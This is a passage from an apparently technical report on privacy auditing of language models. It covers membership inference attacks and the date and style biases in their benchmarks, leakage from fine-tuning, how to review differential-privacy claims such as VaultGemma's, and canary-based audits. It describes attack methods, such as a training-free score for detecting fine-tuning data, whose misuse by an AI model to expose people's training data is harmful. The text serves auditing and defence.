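*Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction for such differences between members and non-members. It gives the extreme example of a "model" that ignores its training data and always produces the same output, so it cannot leak anything. If the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023, anyone can tell them apart by topic and vocabulary, and a careless audit would count this as leakage from the model.

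### Attacks that detected dates

Companies rarely publish their training data, so researchers attacking large language models in 2023 and 2024 often had to assemble sets of members (texts used in training) and non-members after a model's release. They usually took members from a source the developer had probably used, and non-members from the same source after the training cutoff, the date at which the model's data ends. One popular collection, WikiMIA, contains Wikipedia passages about events, with members from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onwards. The best attack on it reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

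Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, showed how much a difference in dates between members and non-members could raise an attack's score. They attacked Pythia, a family of open models trained on a public collection called the Pile. When the non-members came from the Pile's test portion, which the models never saw, none of five attacks exceeded an AUC of 0.6, except on computer code. The researchers then kept Wikipedia articles from before March 2020 as members but used articles created from August 2023 onwards as non-members. With no change to the model, the best attack's AUC on the largest one rose from 0.58 to 0.80.

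Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK: Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, introduced a simple check for this problem. They trained a classifier on 80% of the texts to tell members from non-members by word counts alone, then tested it on the other 20%. The classifier never queried a language model, so it could not detect memorisation. It still reached an AUC of 0.99 on WikiMIA, mainly from the years mentioned in the passages. On a collection of book excerpts it reached 0.94, compared with 0.88 for the best attack on GPT-3.

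Matching members and non-members on obvious features may not be enough. In one collection of books from the free library Project Gutenberg, the two sets had similar original publication dates, but the classifier could separate them almost perfectly because the library had changed the standard text it adds to its books. After Meeus and colleagues removed the first and last tenth of each book, the AUC was still 0.89.

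Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, found the same flaw in eight collections, including one of captioned images. On WikiMIA, at an FPR of 5%, the best published attack identified 43% of members, while a word-count classifier identified 95% and a rule based only on the latest date in each passage identified 52%.

The tests could not distinguish memorisation from a change in dates or style, so a high score was not evidence of either. The models may still have memorised some of their training data.

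### Finding comparable texts

The most reliable solution is for the developer to set aside a random portion of the data before training. When Meeus and colleagues applied their classifier to random samples from the Pile's training and test portions, its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55. They also ran eleven attacks on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a lightly filtered version of this split that excluded computer code. Every AUC was between 0.47 and 0.54, including those of newer attacks that had appeared to outperform older ones.

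Even after a random split, non-members can still overlap with the training data because unrelated texts share phrases. This overlap makes members harder to detect. Duan and colleagues found that, on average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in its training data. For computer code, the share was 77%.

Removing the overlapping non-members can create a new difference between the sets. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with little overlap, the best attack's AUC on medical papers rose from 0.56 to 0.79. Meeus and colleagues' classifier, which did not use the model, reached 0.78 on medical papers filtered the same way. The filter had evidently left a set of unusual papers. Duan and colleagues had warned against using the filter to build test sets.

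Another option is to choose texts from just before and just after the training cutoff. Meeus and colleagues did this with scientific papers from February and March 2023, and their classifier's AUC fell to 0.53. But Das and colleagues found that the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or "iccvfinalcopy", a term linked to a conference with a submission deadline that month. Using a list of rare words, they identified 2.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, slightly more than the best attack on the model (2.5%). An AUC close to 0.5 therefore doesn't rule out differences that matter at low false-positive rates.

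Newer benchmarks include such checks. *CheckMIABench* (2026) tests a copy of the model saved partway through training, with the data already used as members and the data still to come as non-members. The two sets are comparable because developers shuffle their data before training.

In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a model family with public data for every training stage. They removed non-members that shared too much text with the training data, then searched for members with a similar vocabulary and, where possible, similar dates and quality. On the resulting data, a word-count classifier had an average AUC of 0.50, and the best of 18 attacks averaged 0.68.

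Results varied widely around that average, depending on the type of text. On data from pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from general text, one of the two best attacks had an average AUC of only 0.59. It did much better on data from a later stage, largely because that data included curated maths problems, which were easier to detect. Shi and colleagues also built a version of the benchmark with deliberately mismatched sets. This changed the attacks' AUCs by up to 0.42, enough to make an attack that does no better than chance appear highly effective.

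Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that membership inference does work on language models if it combines evidence from several documents. This approach is probably more useful to a publisher with a large archive than to someone who wants to know whether a single medical letter was in the training data.

### How much a strong attack can find

Poor results on fair comparison sets could mean that language models reveal little about membership, or that the attacks are weak. Most attacks on large models don't use shadow models, because training even one is expensive.

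Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested the second explanation by running LiRA with many shadow models. They trained over 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on random samples of up to 50 million web texts. Each attack used 128 shadow models, and doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

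When Hayes and colleagues trained models in the usual way, with a single pass over a dataset suited to each model's size, LiRA's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.70, which is clearly but only modestly better than guessing. The 85-million-parameter model was the most vulnerable, while the AUC for the billion-parameter model was only 0.55. But when they trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the larger models leaked more.

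Repeated training also raised the AUC. For a 44-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74 when the model was trained twice on half of the data instead of once on all of it. For a 140-million-parameter model, it reached 0.80 after ten passes. But at very low false-positive rates, the extra passes did not clearly help the attack and sometimes made it less successful.

Even with all these shadow models, an attacker would have struggled to identify individual members. Hayes and colleagues looked at the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model. Of these, 713 were members, compared with an expected 500 from guessing. Training the model on the same data in a different order could also change whether LiRA classified a given text as a member.

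None of the 713 members was easy to extract. Even for the most exposed one, an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of reproducing 50 tokens of it. Detecting that a text was in the training data and getting the model to repeat it are therefore separate risks. A model with an AUC near 0.5 on randomly chosen texts may still be able to repeat a few passages word for word, since these would hardly affect the average.

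Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what attacks that use less compute could achieve in this setting. That is reasonable for current methods, but a better attack may exist. Their largest model was also far smaller than today's commercial models, and they used only general web text.

### Why fine-tuning is riskier

Private data usually enters a language model during fine-tuning. The dataset is much smaller than in pretraining, and the model is often trained on it several times, so each text has more influence. The attacker may also have the base model and can compare it with the fine-tuned model to look for what has changed.

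Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski (2026), in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models*, built a cheap attack on this idea. It needs one pass of the text through each of the two models, and no shadow models. The attacker considers only the places where the fine-tuned model's first choice for the next token is wrong. At each of them, the attacker compares the log-probabilities that the two models give to the correct token. The score is

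EZ = total of the increases / total of the decreases

Suppose the attacker tests a patient's letter. If the increases total 12 and the decreases total 3, the score is 4, which suggests that the model was trained on the letter. For an unseen letter, the totals might be 6 and 5, for a score of 1.2. The attack focuses on the model's mistakes because both models tend to be confident about easy tokens, whether or not the text was in the training data.

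When GPT-2, a small older model, was fine-tuned on 10,000 sequences of news text, the attack identified 82.6% of members at an FPR of 1% and 33.1% at an FPR of 0.1%. The result depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. With LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones, the share of members identified at an FPR of 1% dropped from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2 and from 99.0% to 17.6% for the larger Llama 2 7B.

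LoRA gave much less protection against a stronger attacker in the benchmark by Marek and colleagues, whose canary tests came up earlier. They compared four ways of adapting Pythia models:

- full fine-tuning, which changes all the parameters
- head fine-tuning, which changes only the last layer
- LoRA
- prefix tuning, which trains additional inputs for the model's layers.

They adjusted the training so that the four methods reached similar losses on new data. Otherwise, a method could have seemed safe only because it had learned less.

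The books, computer code and emails used for adaptation resembled the Pile, on which the models had been pretrained, and one of the book datasets was part of the pretraining data. The chat dialogues with summaries and the German Wikipedia articles did not resemble the Pile. The main attack was RMIA with one shadow model, fine-tuned in the same way as the target on other data from the same source. The table shows the attack's average AUC for Pythia 1B, without differential privacy and with two values of ε.

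| Method | Unlike the Pile, no DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Similar to the Pile, no DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Head fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Without differential privacy, the attack was almost perfect in most cases. LoRA resisted it best on the chat dialogues, where the attack's AUC was 0.86. When the attacker compared against the public base model instead of a shadow model, the AUC for the same dialogues was 0.51. An auditor who ran only this second attack, which takes less compute, would have concluded that the model was safe.

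The choice of attack also affects how protective ε = 8 appears. Attacks that used the base model had an average AUC of 0.51 on data unlike the Pile and 0.55 on similar data, while RMIA with a shadow model averaged 0.73 and 0.78.

Marek and colleagues conclude that adaptation data leaks more when it resembles the pretraining data, even without any overlap. At ε = 8, books that were in the pretraining data and unseen books from the same source leaked about equally, with AUCs of 0.76 and 0.77. The broader comparison between similar and dissimilar data is less clear, because the gap is large for prefix tuning, small for full fine-tuning, and reversed for head fine-tuning.

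Some of the results for ε = 0.1 are higher than differential privacy should allow. With a negligible δ, the AUC of any attack on a single protected unit is at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε), or about 0.53 at this ε, but full fine-tuning on similar data gave 0.75. If differential privacy was applied correctly, something else must have contributed. The members and non-members may have differed, or the privacy unit may have been too small. The guarantee covered one chunk of 256 tokens, but a book fills many chunks, so the model could learn more about the book than about any one chunk. With the base model for comparison, the average AUC was 0.51, within the limit. Marek and colleagues' advice to use an ε below 0.1 therefore depends partly on results that need further explanation.

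### Why one stage is not enough

Marek and colleagues distinguish four audits. An auditor can test the pretrained model for pretraining data, test the adapted model for adaptation data, test whether the adapted model still leaks pretraining data, or use access to both models to examine both datasets together.

An audit of the adaptation data alone can make a model seem safer than it is, because differential privacy during adaptation protects only that data. Marek and colleagues tested adapted models on 505 passages from the Pile that a larger Pythia model was known to have memorised. After most adaptations, the models could still reproduce more than 460 of them. Prefix tuning with ε = 0.1 reduced the number to about 430.

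It can also be hard to tell which training stage caused a leak. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on its files, which include a patient's case that a doctor also published on the web. The model may have memorized the text during pretraining, fine-tuning or both. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model helps to separate these possibilities.

### Preparing a fair test

The hospital should choose its comparison set before fine-tuning its report-writing model. For example, it could randomly select 2,000 of 100,000 patients and leave all their reports out of the training data. It should select patients rather than reports because reports about the same patient often repeat text. If half of a patient's reports were in the training data, the other half would not be good non-members.

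Reports written after training are a poor choice of non-members for a membership test, because a new drug or report template could be enough to distinguish them from the training reports. They can still serve as a comparison in an extraction test that requires 50 matching tokens. If the hospital has already used all its data for training, it can fine-tune a test version of the model on reports from a random half of the patients and use the other half's reports as non-members.

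Before running any attack, the hospital should test whether a word-count classifier can tell the two sets apart, again splitting the data by patient. The AUC should be close to 0.5. With 200 independent test texts from each set, it could range from about 0.44 to 0.56 by chance, so a larger sample is better. The hospital should also look for rare words or dates that identify a few members with almost no false alarms. If it finds a difference, it should fix the sets and repeat the check. Even an AUC of 0.5 does not prove that the sets are equivalent, as Meeus and colleagues point out, because a more sophisticated classifier might still separate them.

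The hospital should then attack the fine-tuned model, using the base model for comparison and, if it has the resources, shadow models fine-tuned on similar reports. It should report the attack's TPR at a low FPR alongside the word-count classifier's TPR at the same FPR, and state what the attacker had access to.

The risk to people in the pretraining data needs a separate entry. If the hospital bought or downloaded a base model whose training data is secret, it cannot build a reliable comparison set for the pretraining data. It can still report the results of its extraction tests, but it should record the membership risk from pretraining as untested.

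## Checking a claim of differential privacy on paper

A hospital that cannot test a base model for leakage of its pretraining data could choose one trained with differential privacy. Differential privacy gives a proven limit on leakage that holds for every attack and requires no comparison data. But the limit depends on several assumptions that the phrase "trained with differential privacy" does not specify.

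NIST's guide to judging such claims is Special Publication 800-226, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). NIST says the final version makes the wording of a December 2023 draft more precise. The draft (Near and Darais, 2023) arranges the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid. The top contains ε and the privacy unit, which measure the guarantee's strength most directly. The middle contains the algorithm, its accuracy and its biases. The bottom contains the assumptions about whom to trust, the security of the raw data and the decision to collect it. Each part depends on those beneath it, so a small ε does not help if an attacker can copy the raw data.

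### Epsilon, delta and the variant

Near and Darais say that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. Many real systems use values between 1 and 20, where the amount of protection depends heavily on the situation.

An ε is also hard to interpret without its δ. Developers often calculate the privacy loss in another variant of the definition and convert the result to (ε, δ) for publication. Near and Darais prefer three of these variants (Rényi, zero-concentrated and Gaussian differential privacy) because they exclude the rare but complete failures that δ permits. However, the developer chooses the δ used in the conversion. In the zero-concentrated variant, which uses a single number ρ, a guarantee of ρ = 0.1 converts to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² or to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. A developer can therefore report an ε about three times smaller for the same model by choosing a larger δ.

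Comparing two products by ε alone can rank them in the wrong order. In Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, a procedure with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Near and Darais recommend converting at δ = 10⁻⁵ in most cases and publishing the original parameters so that others can repeat the conversion.

### The privacy unit

Near and Darais consider the privacy unit in many ways more important than ε. If the unit is a single event, a guarantee for taxi data protects one trip but not the passenger's home address, which appears in many trips. A similar guarantee for smart-meter data protects one reading but not a household's pattern of electricity use.

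A reviewer can test the claim by writing down two situations that an attacker might want to tell apart and checking whether the corresponding datasets differ by only one of the units that the guarantee protects. For example, an attacker may want to know whether a patient has never had HIV treatment or has had it for two years. If each visit produces a record, the two datasets differ by dozens of records, and a guarantee for one record doesn't directly cover the difference.

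The safest default is to protect all of one person's data. A developer can do this by limiting the number of records kept per person and adding enough noise to hide them all. A limit that resets every day or month is weaker, because it does not protect habits that continue from one period to the next.

Even this default has gaps for text. If one person's email describes another person's illness, it is unclear whose data the email is. Ponomareva and colleagues also say that it is hard to find a suitable unit for text. A hospital could treat all the letters about one patient as a unit, but it would also have to search relatives' files for mentions of that patient.

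### Tuning runs and repeated releases

Privacy losses add up when models are trained repeatedly on the same data. If a hospital retrains its classifier every month on the same patients, with ε = 1 each time, the simple upper bound on the total after a year is ε = 12. A vendor who states the figure for a single version understates the patients' exposure. Querying a model trained with differential privacy does not weaken its guarantee, no matter how many queries are made.

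The guarantee also doesn't cover anything else the hospital releases from the same data. An exact table of rare diagnoses is just as risky if the hospital also publishes a differentially private model.

Developers often train several private versions of a model with different settings and keep the best. The choice depends on the data, so it can leak information even if nobody outside sees the other versions. The 2023 draft does not mention this extra privacy loss in its section on machine learning, so a reviewer should ask about it separately. The extra privacy loss may be smaller than researchers used to think, since a new analysis in Xiang (2026), *Revisiting Differentially Private Hyper-parameter Tuning*, cut the estimate by more than half. A developer can also avoid it by choosing the settings on public data.

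### The code and the raw data

A correct proof does not guarantee privacy if the program departs from the algorithm in the proof. For example, computers store numbers with limited precision, so a small amount of noise can vanish when added to a very large number. Near and Darais strongly recommend well-tested libraries over a developer's own code. The reviewer should also check that the program draws its random groups of training examples the way the privacy accountant assumes; otherwise the calculated ε may be too low. A document review can establish which library the developer used and who examined the rest of the code, but it will miss many errors that an experiment could reveal.

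Most differentially private training follows the central model, in which one trusted organisation holds the raw data. The noise added during training protects individuals' data from people who receive the trained model, but not from the organisation itself or anyone who breaks into its computers. In the local model, each person instead adds noise to their own data before handing it over. This requires so much noise that developers rarely use the local model for machine learning.

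The reviewer should also ask how well the model works. Near and Darais say that private training currently works best with simple models and very large datasets, and that noise tends to harm small groups more. In one of their examples, private classifiers trained on US census data predicted people's type of housing much more accurately for the majority race than for all others combined. The example doesn't include a classifier trained without noise, so it doesn't show how much of the gap the noise caused. A hospital could measure the effect of noise on its own classifier by training it with and without noise and comparing the results for patients with rare diseases.

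### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, in September 2025. Google's paper, *VaultGemma*, describes it as the largest open-weight language model trained from the start with differential privacy. Experts consulted for *We Need a Standard* (2025) named nine kinds of information that a privacy label should contain, including the privacy unit, the algorithm's settings and the results of practical tests. Google's unusually detailed documentation includes all three, but it leaves some of the reviewer's questions unanswered.

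| Question | Answer for VaultGemma |
|---|---|
| What are ε and δ? | ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| What is the privacy unit? | One sequence of 1,024 tokens; repeated sequences count as separate units |
| Which variant? | (ε, δ), comparing training with a sequence and with that sequence blanked out |
| Does ε include tuning runs? | Not stated |
| Are there other releases from the same data? | Yes, the Gemma 2 models, trained without differential privacy |
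| Who sees the raw data? | Google, as in the central model |
| Was the code checked? | Google used its published libraries for the clipping, noise and accounting, but wrote its own data loader; no outside review mentioned |

Google made many smaller tuning runs to choose the settings, including seven with different learning rates for each configuration. If these runs used the same text, a full privacy accounting would have to include them. Google also reused a tokenizer (the program that divides text into tokens) that it had built without differential privacy, so the guarantee does not cover anything the tokenizer's vocabulary might reveal.

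The δ is also worth checking. VaultGemma's dataset contains 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences. Multiplying this by δ gives 1.4, so the stated ε and δ alone would permit a procedure that published one or two sequences in full. DP-SGD does not fail in this way, but a reader would need to know that Google used it, which is another reason to ask for more than ε and δ.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee limits only the leakage that VaultGemma itself adds. It cannot undo any leakage from the Gemma 2 models, which Google had already trained on the same mixture of data. If a hospital fine-tunes VaultGemma on patient letters without differential privacy, the guarantee does not cover the letters.

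Private training clearly reduced performance. The table shows four of Google's benchmarks and the FactScore results from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026). FactScore is the average share of a model's factual statements that a reference source supports.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science questions) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
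| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| SIQA (questions about social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| FactScore, AI topics | 43.2% | 51.9% | 27.7% |
| FactScore, science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private training probably accounts for only part of the performance gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3, because VaultGemma also uses the older Gemma 2 architecture and training recipe.

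The same memorisation test found no memorised text in VaultGemma but some in every Gemma model trained without differential privacy. VaultGemma's small size may have contributed to this difference, since larger models tend to memorise more. The test covered about a million passages, so it could still have missed a memorisation rate of up to three in a million.

### One sequence or many

For a secret that occurs in only one training sequence, the proof gives more assurance than the test. Suppose one sequence contains a random nine-digit number that appears nowhere else. If VaultGemma had been trained without that sequence, an attacker with access to the model would have a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the number on the first try. Training on the sequence can raise that chance to at most e² times as high, plus δ, or about 7.5 in a billion.

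The guarantee weakens quickly if the number appears in several sequences. For k sequences, the limit on the attacker's chance of success is

e^(kε) · (chance without the sequences) + δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

| Sequences containing the number | Highest chance that the first guess is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 in a billion |
| 7 | 0.12% |
| 10 | 49% |
| 11 | no useful limit |

Such repetition is realistic. Google sampled most sources fewer than three times but some documents up to seven times. It also split some documents across several sequences, and the web contains many copies of popular texts. The chances given here are upper limits, and the true ones may be far lower. Still, someone whose phone number is on a dozen websites cannot rely on the stated guarantee.

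No choice of settings would fully protect a private fact that many texts repeat. A language model has to learn facts that many texts mention, such as the capital of France, and the training procedure has no way to separate these from the private ones. A larger privacy unit would help when all the copies come from one person or document, but not when strangers have copied the fact.

### What a large epsilon means

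VaultGemma's ε of 2 is low for deep learning, where developers often accept values near 10. Experts disagree about how much protection the larger values offer.

On a sceptical reading, guarantees with a large ε offer very little protection. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) says that the assumptions of differential privacy fail when ε is large, so developers still have to test for leakage. The limit that ε sets on leakage still holds, but it rules out so few attacks that it is of little use. Near and Darais add that, in some experiments, values towards the upper end of the range from 1 to 20 did not protect people meaningfully.

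On the milder reading, the problem is mostly how developers report the guarantee. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, point out that a run of DP-SGD satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs at once, with a smaller ε for each larger δ. Anyone who looks at only one pair has to allow for attacks that the other pairs rule out. In their example, a single pair allows an attack with a true-positive rate of 99.95% at a false-positive rate of 10%, while the full analysis of the same training run limits the true-positive rate to 61%.

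They recommend reporting a number called μ, from Gaussian differential privacy. Imagine two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and μ. For an attacker, deciding whether a record was in the training data is at least as hard as telling from one random draw which curve it came from. The limit on the attack is

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the first curve is below x. Kulynych describes a DP-SGD run with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, for which μ is 1.57. The two ways of stating this guarantee give very different limits:

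| FPR | Highest TPR, from ε and δ alone | Highest TPR, from μ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.97% | 6% |
| 1% | 99.97% | 22% |
| 10% | 99.97% | 61% |

The US census figure of ε = 19.61 has a similar explanation. The Census Bureau stated its original guarantee in the zero-concentrated variant of differential privacy, then converted it at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the original guarantee to calculate which ε, with δ at zero, would allow an attacker the same TPR. It was about 4.25 at an FPR of 1% and 2.94 at 5%.

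These numbers look much better than 19.61, but they still allow strong attacks. An ε of 4.25 allows a TPR of 70% at an FPR of 1%. Even the table's 6% limit is slightly above the TPR, at the same FPR, of the hypothetical attack that exposed 500 patients in a psychiatric register.

Measured leakage is often lower than the formal limits. Aerni and colleagues' attack found few canaries in a classifier with an ε above 100 million, but it found most of them in one trained with slightly less noise, a jump that no one could have predicted from the formal guarantee. But Marek and colleagues' strongest attack did much better than chance on language models even at ε = 8.

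A large ε does not by itself show that a model leaks or that it is safe. A hospital whose vendor states ε = 8 should ask for the Gaussian differential privacy parameter μ or the full curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, and should test the model with attacks before relying on it. At ε = 1, with a negligible δ and the patient as the unit of privacy, the proof alone gives useful protection if the code is correct.

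### What the guarantee does not promise

Differential privacy does not hide facts about a group, such as a high risk of lung cancer among smokers. An insurer could learn this from a differentially private medical model and charge a known smoker more, even if the guarantee holds.

The EDPB's draft guidelines also accept such inferences, and *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) counts differential privacy as formal evidence of anonymity under the draft. But the EDPB's with-and-without comparison removes all data about one person. A guarantee for a person matches this directly, but a guarantee for a 1,024-token sequence matches it only if the developer can show that nobody's data appears in more than one sequence.

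## Checking a claim of differential privacy by experiment

When a developer claims differential privacy, a privacy audit can reveal programming errors that a document review would miss. The auditor attacks the model, or copies trained the same way, and calculates how large ε must be for the attack to succeed as often as it did.

### From an attack to a lower limit

Rearranging the limit that differential privacy sets on any attack, TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, gives

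ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

With a TPR of 10%, an FPR of 0.1% and a negligible δ, the right-hand side is ln(100), or about 4.6.

The same reasoning applies to an attack that recognises non-members. Melis and colleagues therefore also calculate ln((TNR − δ) / FNR), where TNR is the share of non-members the attack correctly identifies and FNR is the share of members it misses. They use the larger of the two results. An attack that recognises non-members can disprove a small ε even if it never identifies a member.

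The figure of 4.6 is only a point estimate, and it depends heavily on a few false alarms. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with a certain patient's record and 1,000 without it, and the attack flags 100 of the models that saw the record and one of the others. The true FPR could be as high as 0.56% and the true TPR as low as 8.2%. Using these values, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that ε is at least 2.7. With 100,000 models of each kind and the same observed rates, this lower bound would be about 4.4.

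Without such a correction, an audit can produce absurd results. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an attack that happens to find one member and raises no false alarms. The formula then gives an infinite ε, but one more false alarm and one more miss could bring the estimate down to zero. Auditors therefore use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true rates compatible with the observed counts.

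### Why the classic audit needs many models

In the classic audit, each trained model provides one observation about one record. Even a perfect attack cannot establish a large ε from a few observations, as this calculation for a negligible δ shows:

| Models trained with the record, and the same number without it | Highest ε that a perfect attack can establish at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.8 |
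| 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |

Real attacks are imperfect, so they need more models, but the classic audit has no built-in ceiling. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025) note in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* that the classic audit's lower bound on ε approaches the true value with the best choice of datasets and enough runs.

The auditor can choose the record that is easiest to detect, because differential privacy has to protect every possible record. Tramèr and colleagues did this to test the code for Backpropagation Clipping, a variant of DP-SGD. Its developers included Near and Darais, who later wrote NIST's guide. The developers reported 98.9% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits with ε = 0.21 and δ = 10⁻⁵, far better than earlier methods.

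Tramèr and colleagues mislabeled a picture of a digit and added a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models on the standard data and 100,000 on the same data plus this picture. Their attack flagged a model if its loss on the picture was below 2.64. It flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the picture and 174 of those trained without it.

At an FPR of 0.174%, an ε of 0.21 allows a TPR of about 0.22%, but the attack achieved 4.9%, which gives a point estimate of 3.3 for ε. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that ε was above 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value, with a probability of error below one in ten billion. They had chosen the picture and the threshold using other models, which they then discarded, so the result did not come from picking the luckiest combination. They estimate that 1,000 models, or about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been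 enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

The cause was a mistake about averaging. Noise in private training must be proportional to the largest effect one example can have. The program averaged the loss over groups of 4,096 examples, which shrank each example's signal, and then clipped the signal. The developers divided the maximum effect by 4,096 as if the averaging came after the clipping, so they added 4,096 times too little noise. They accepted the finding and set out to add more noise, which made the model considerably less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other programs.

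The attack showed that the program was faulty, but the researchers had to read the code to find out why. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (Cebere, Erb and colleagues, 2026) describes a less demanding way to locate such errors, for auditors who have the code. The auditor runs the program on two datasets that differ in one record and replays the same noisy results in both runs. Any step that should depend only on those results must then behave identically. If it does not, raw data has leaked into it. The auditor also measures how much the extra record changes the input to each noise-adding step, and compares this with the maximum that the program declares, which was too low in Backpropagation Clipping.

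Researchers found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. Near and Darais's advice to use a well-tested library is still sensible, but a hospital that follows it should also test its complete training program.

### One training run

Few organisations can train a large model even twice for the sake of an audit. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, replaced many models with many canaries in one model:

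1. Prepare a set of canaries and flip a fair coin for each one to decide whether to include it.
2. Train the model once, on the real data and the included canaries.
3. Give every canary a score, such as how much training reduced the model's loss on it.
4. Guess that the canaries with the highest scores were included and those with the lowest scores were not. Abstain on the rest.
5. Compare the number of correct guesses with the number that the claimed ε allows.

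Each canary should match the privacy unit. If the guarantee protects all of a patient's data, a canary has to be an invented patient's whole file.

Before the auditor sees the model, the odds that a given canary was included are 1 to 1. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, the model can change these odds by at most a factor of e^ε. A guess is therefore correct with a probability of at most

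e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The probability of guessing correctly is at most 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4. Steinke and colleagues proved that this limit holds for each canary even if the auditor already knows the answers for the previous ones. The chance of at least a given number of correct guesses is therefore no higher than under a binomial distribution with this limit as its success probability. Earlier researchers who attacked many records in one model had to assume that the results were independent, but the proof makes this assumption unnecessary.

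Suppose the auditor makes one guess about each of 1,000 canaries and gets 900 right. A success rate of 90% corresponds to ε = ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, but some of the correct guesses may be luck. If the true success rate were 88.3%, the auditor would get at least 900 right 5% of the time. The lower limit at 95% confidence is therefore ln(0.883/0.117), or about 2.0. The result disproves a claim of ε = 1, under which an attack could get at most about 731 guesses right on average. It is compatible with ε = 4, which allows about 982. A δ of 10⁻⁵ would hardly change the calculation.

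Abstaining on the less clear canaries can raise the limit, even though it leaves far fewer guesses. If the auditor guesses only about the 100 clearest canaries and gets 97 right, the limit is about 2.5. The auditor should fix the number of guesses in advance or choose it using separate data. Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers and reported the best result, which they acknowledge makes their stated confidence somewhat too high.

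### The gap between measured and proved epsilon

Steinke and colleagues tested the method on an image classifier trained with DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 canaries. The setup strongly favored the auditor because the auditor saw the model after every training step and the canaries were artificial gradients inserted directly into training.

| Proved upper limit on ε | Measured lower limit |
|---|---|
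| 1 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 3.5 |

The canaries lowered the classifier's accuracy from 78% to 76% at ε = 8.

These results suggest which errors the audit would catch. If a developer claimed ε = 1 but a bug raised the true value to 2, the audit would probably measure about 1.2 and expose the error. If the developer claimed 4 and the true value was 8, the audit would measure about 3.5 and miss the error. A one-run audit is therefore good at detecting large errors, such as a missing factor of 4,096, but it can miss a doubling of ε.

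An auditor who can only add ordinary images and examine the final model detects less leakage. In this setting, adding more real training data greatly weakened the audit. Steinke and colleagues could not tell whether the model really leaked less to such an auditor or whether the attack was too weak to detect the leakage.

Part of the gap comes from the method itself. Steinke and colleagues imagined a simple program that publishes a noisy version of each coin flip, with an exact ε of 4.38 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the auditor sees 100,000 of these values and makes the best possible guesses, the highest lower limit on ε is 2.68, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510. The auditor can't raise this limit by guessing more often, because accuracy falls, or less often, because luck could then explain more of the result. The proof must also allow for contrived programs that can reveal many answers at once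 even when δ is small.

Keinan and colleagues identified three reasons why one-run audits fall short, and illustrated each with a program that has no differential privacy at all:

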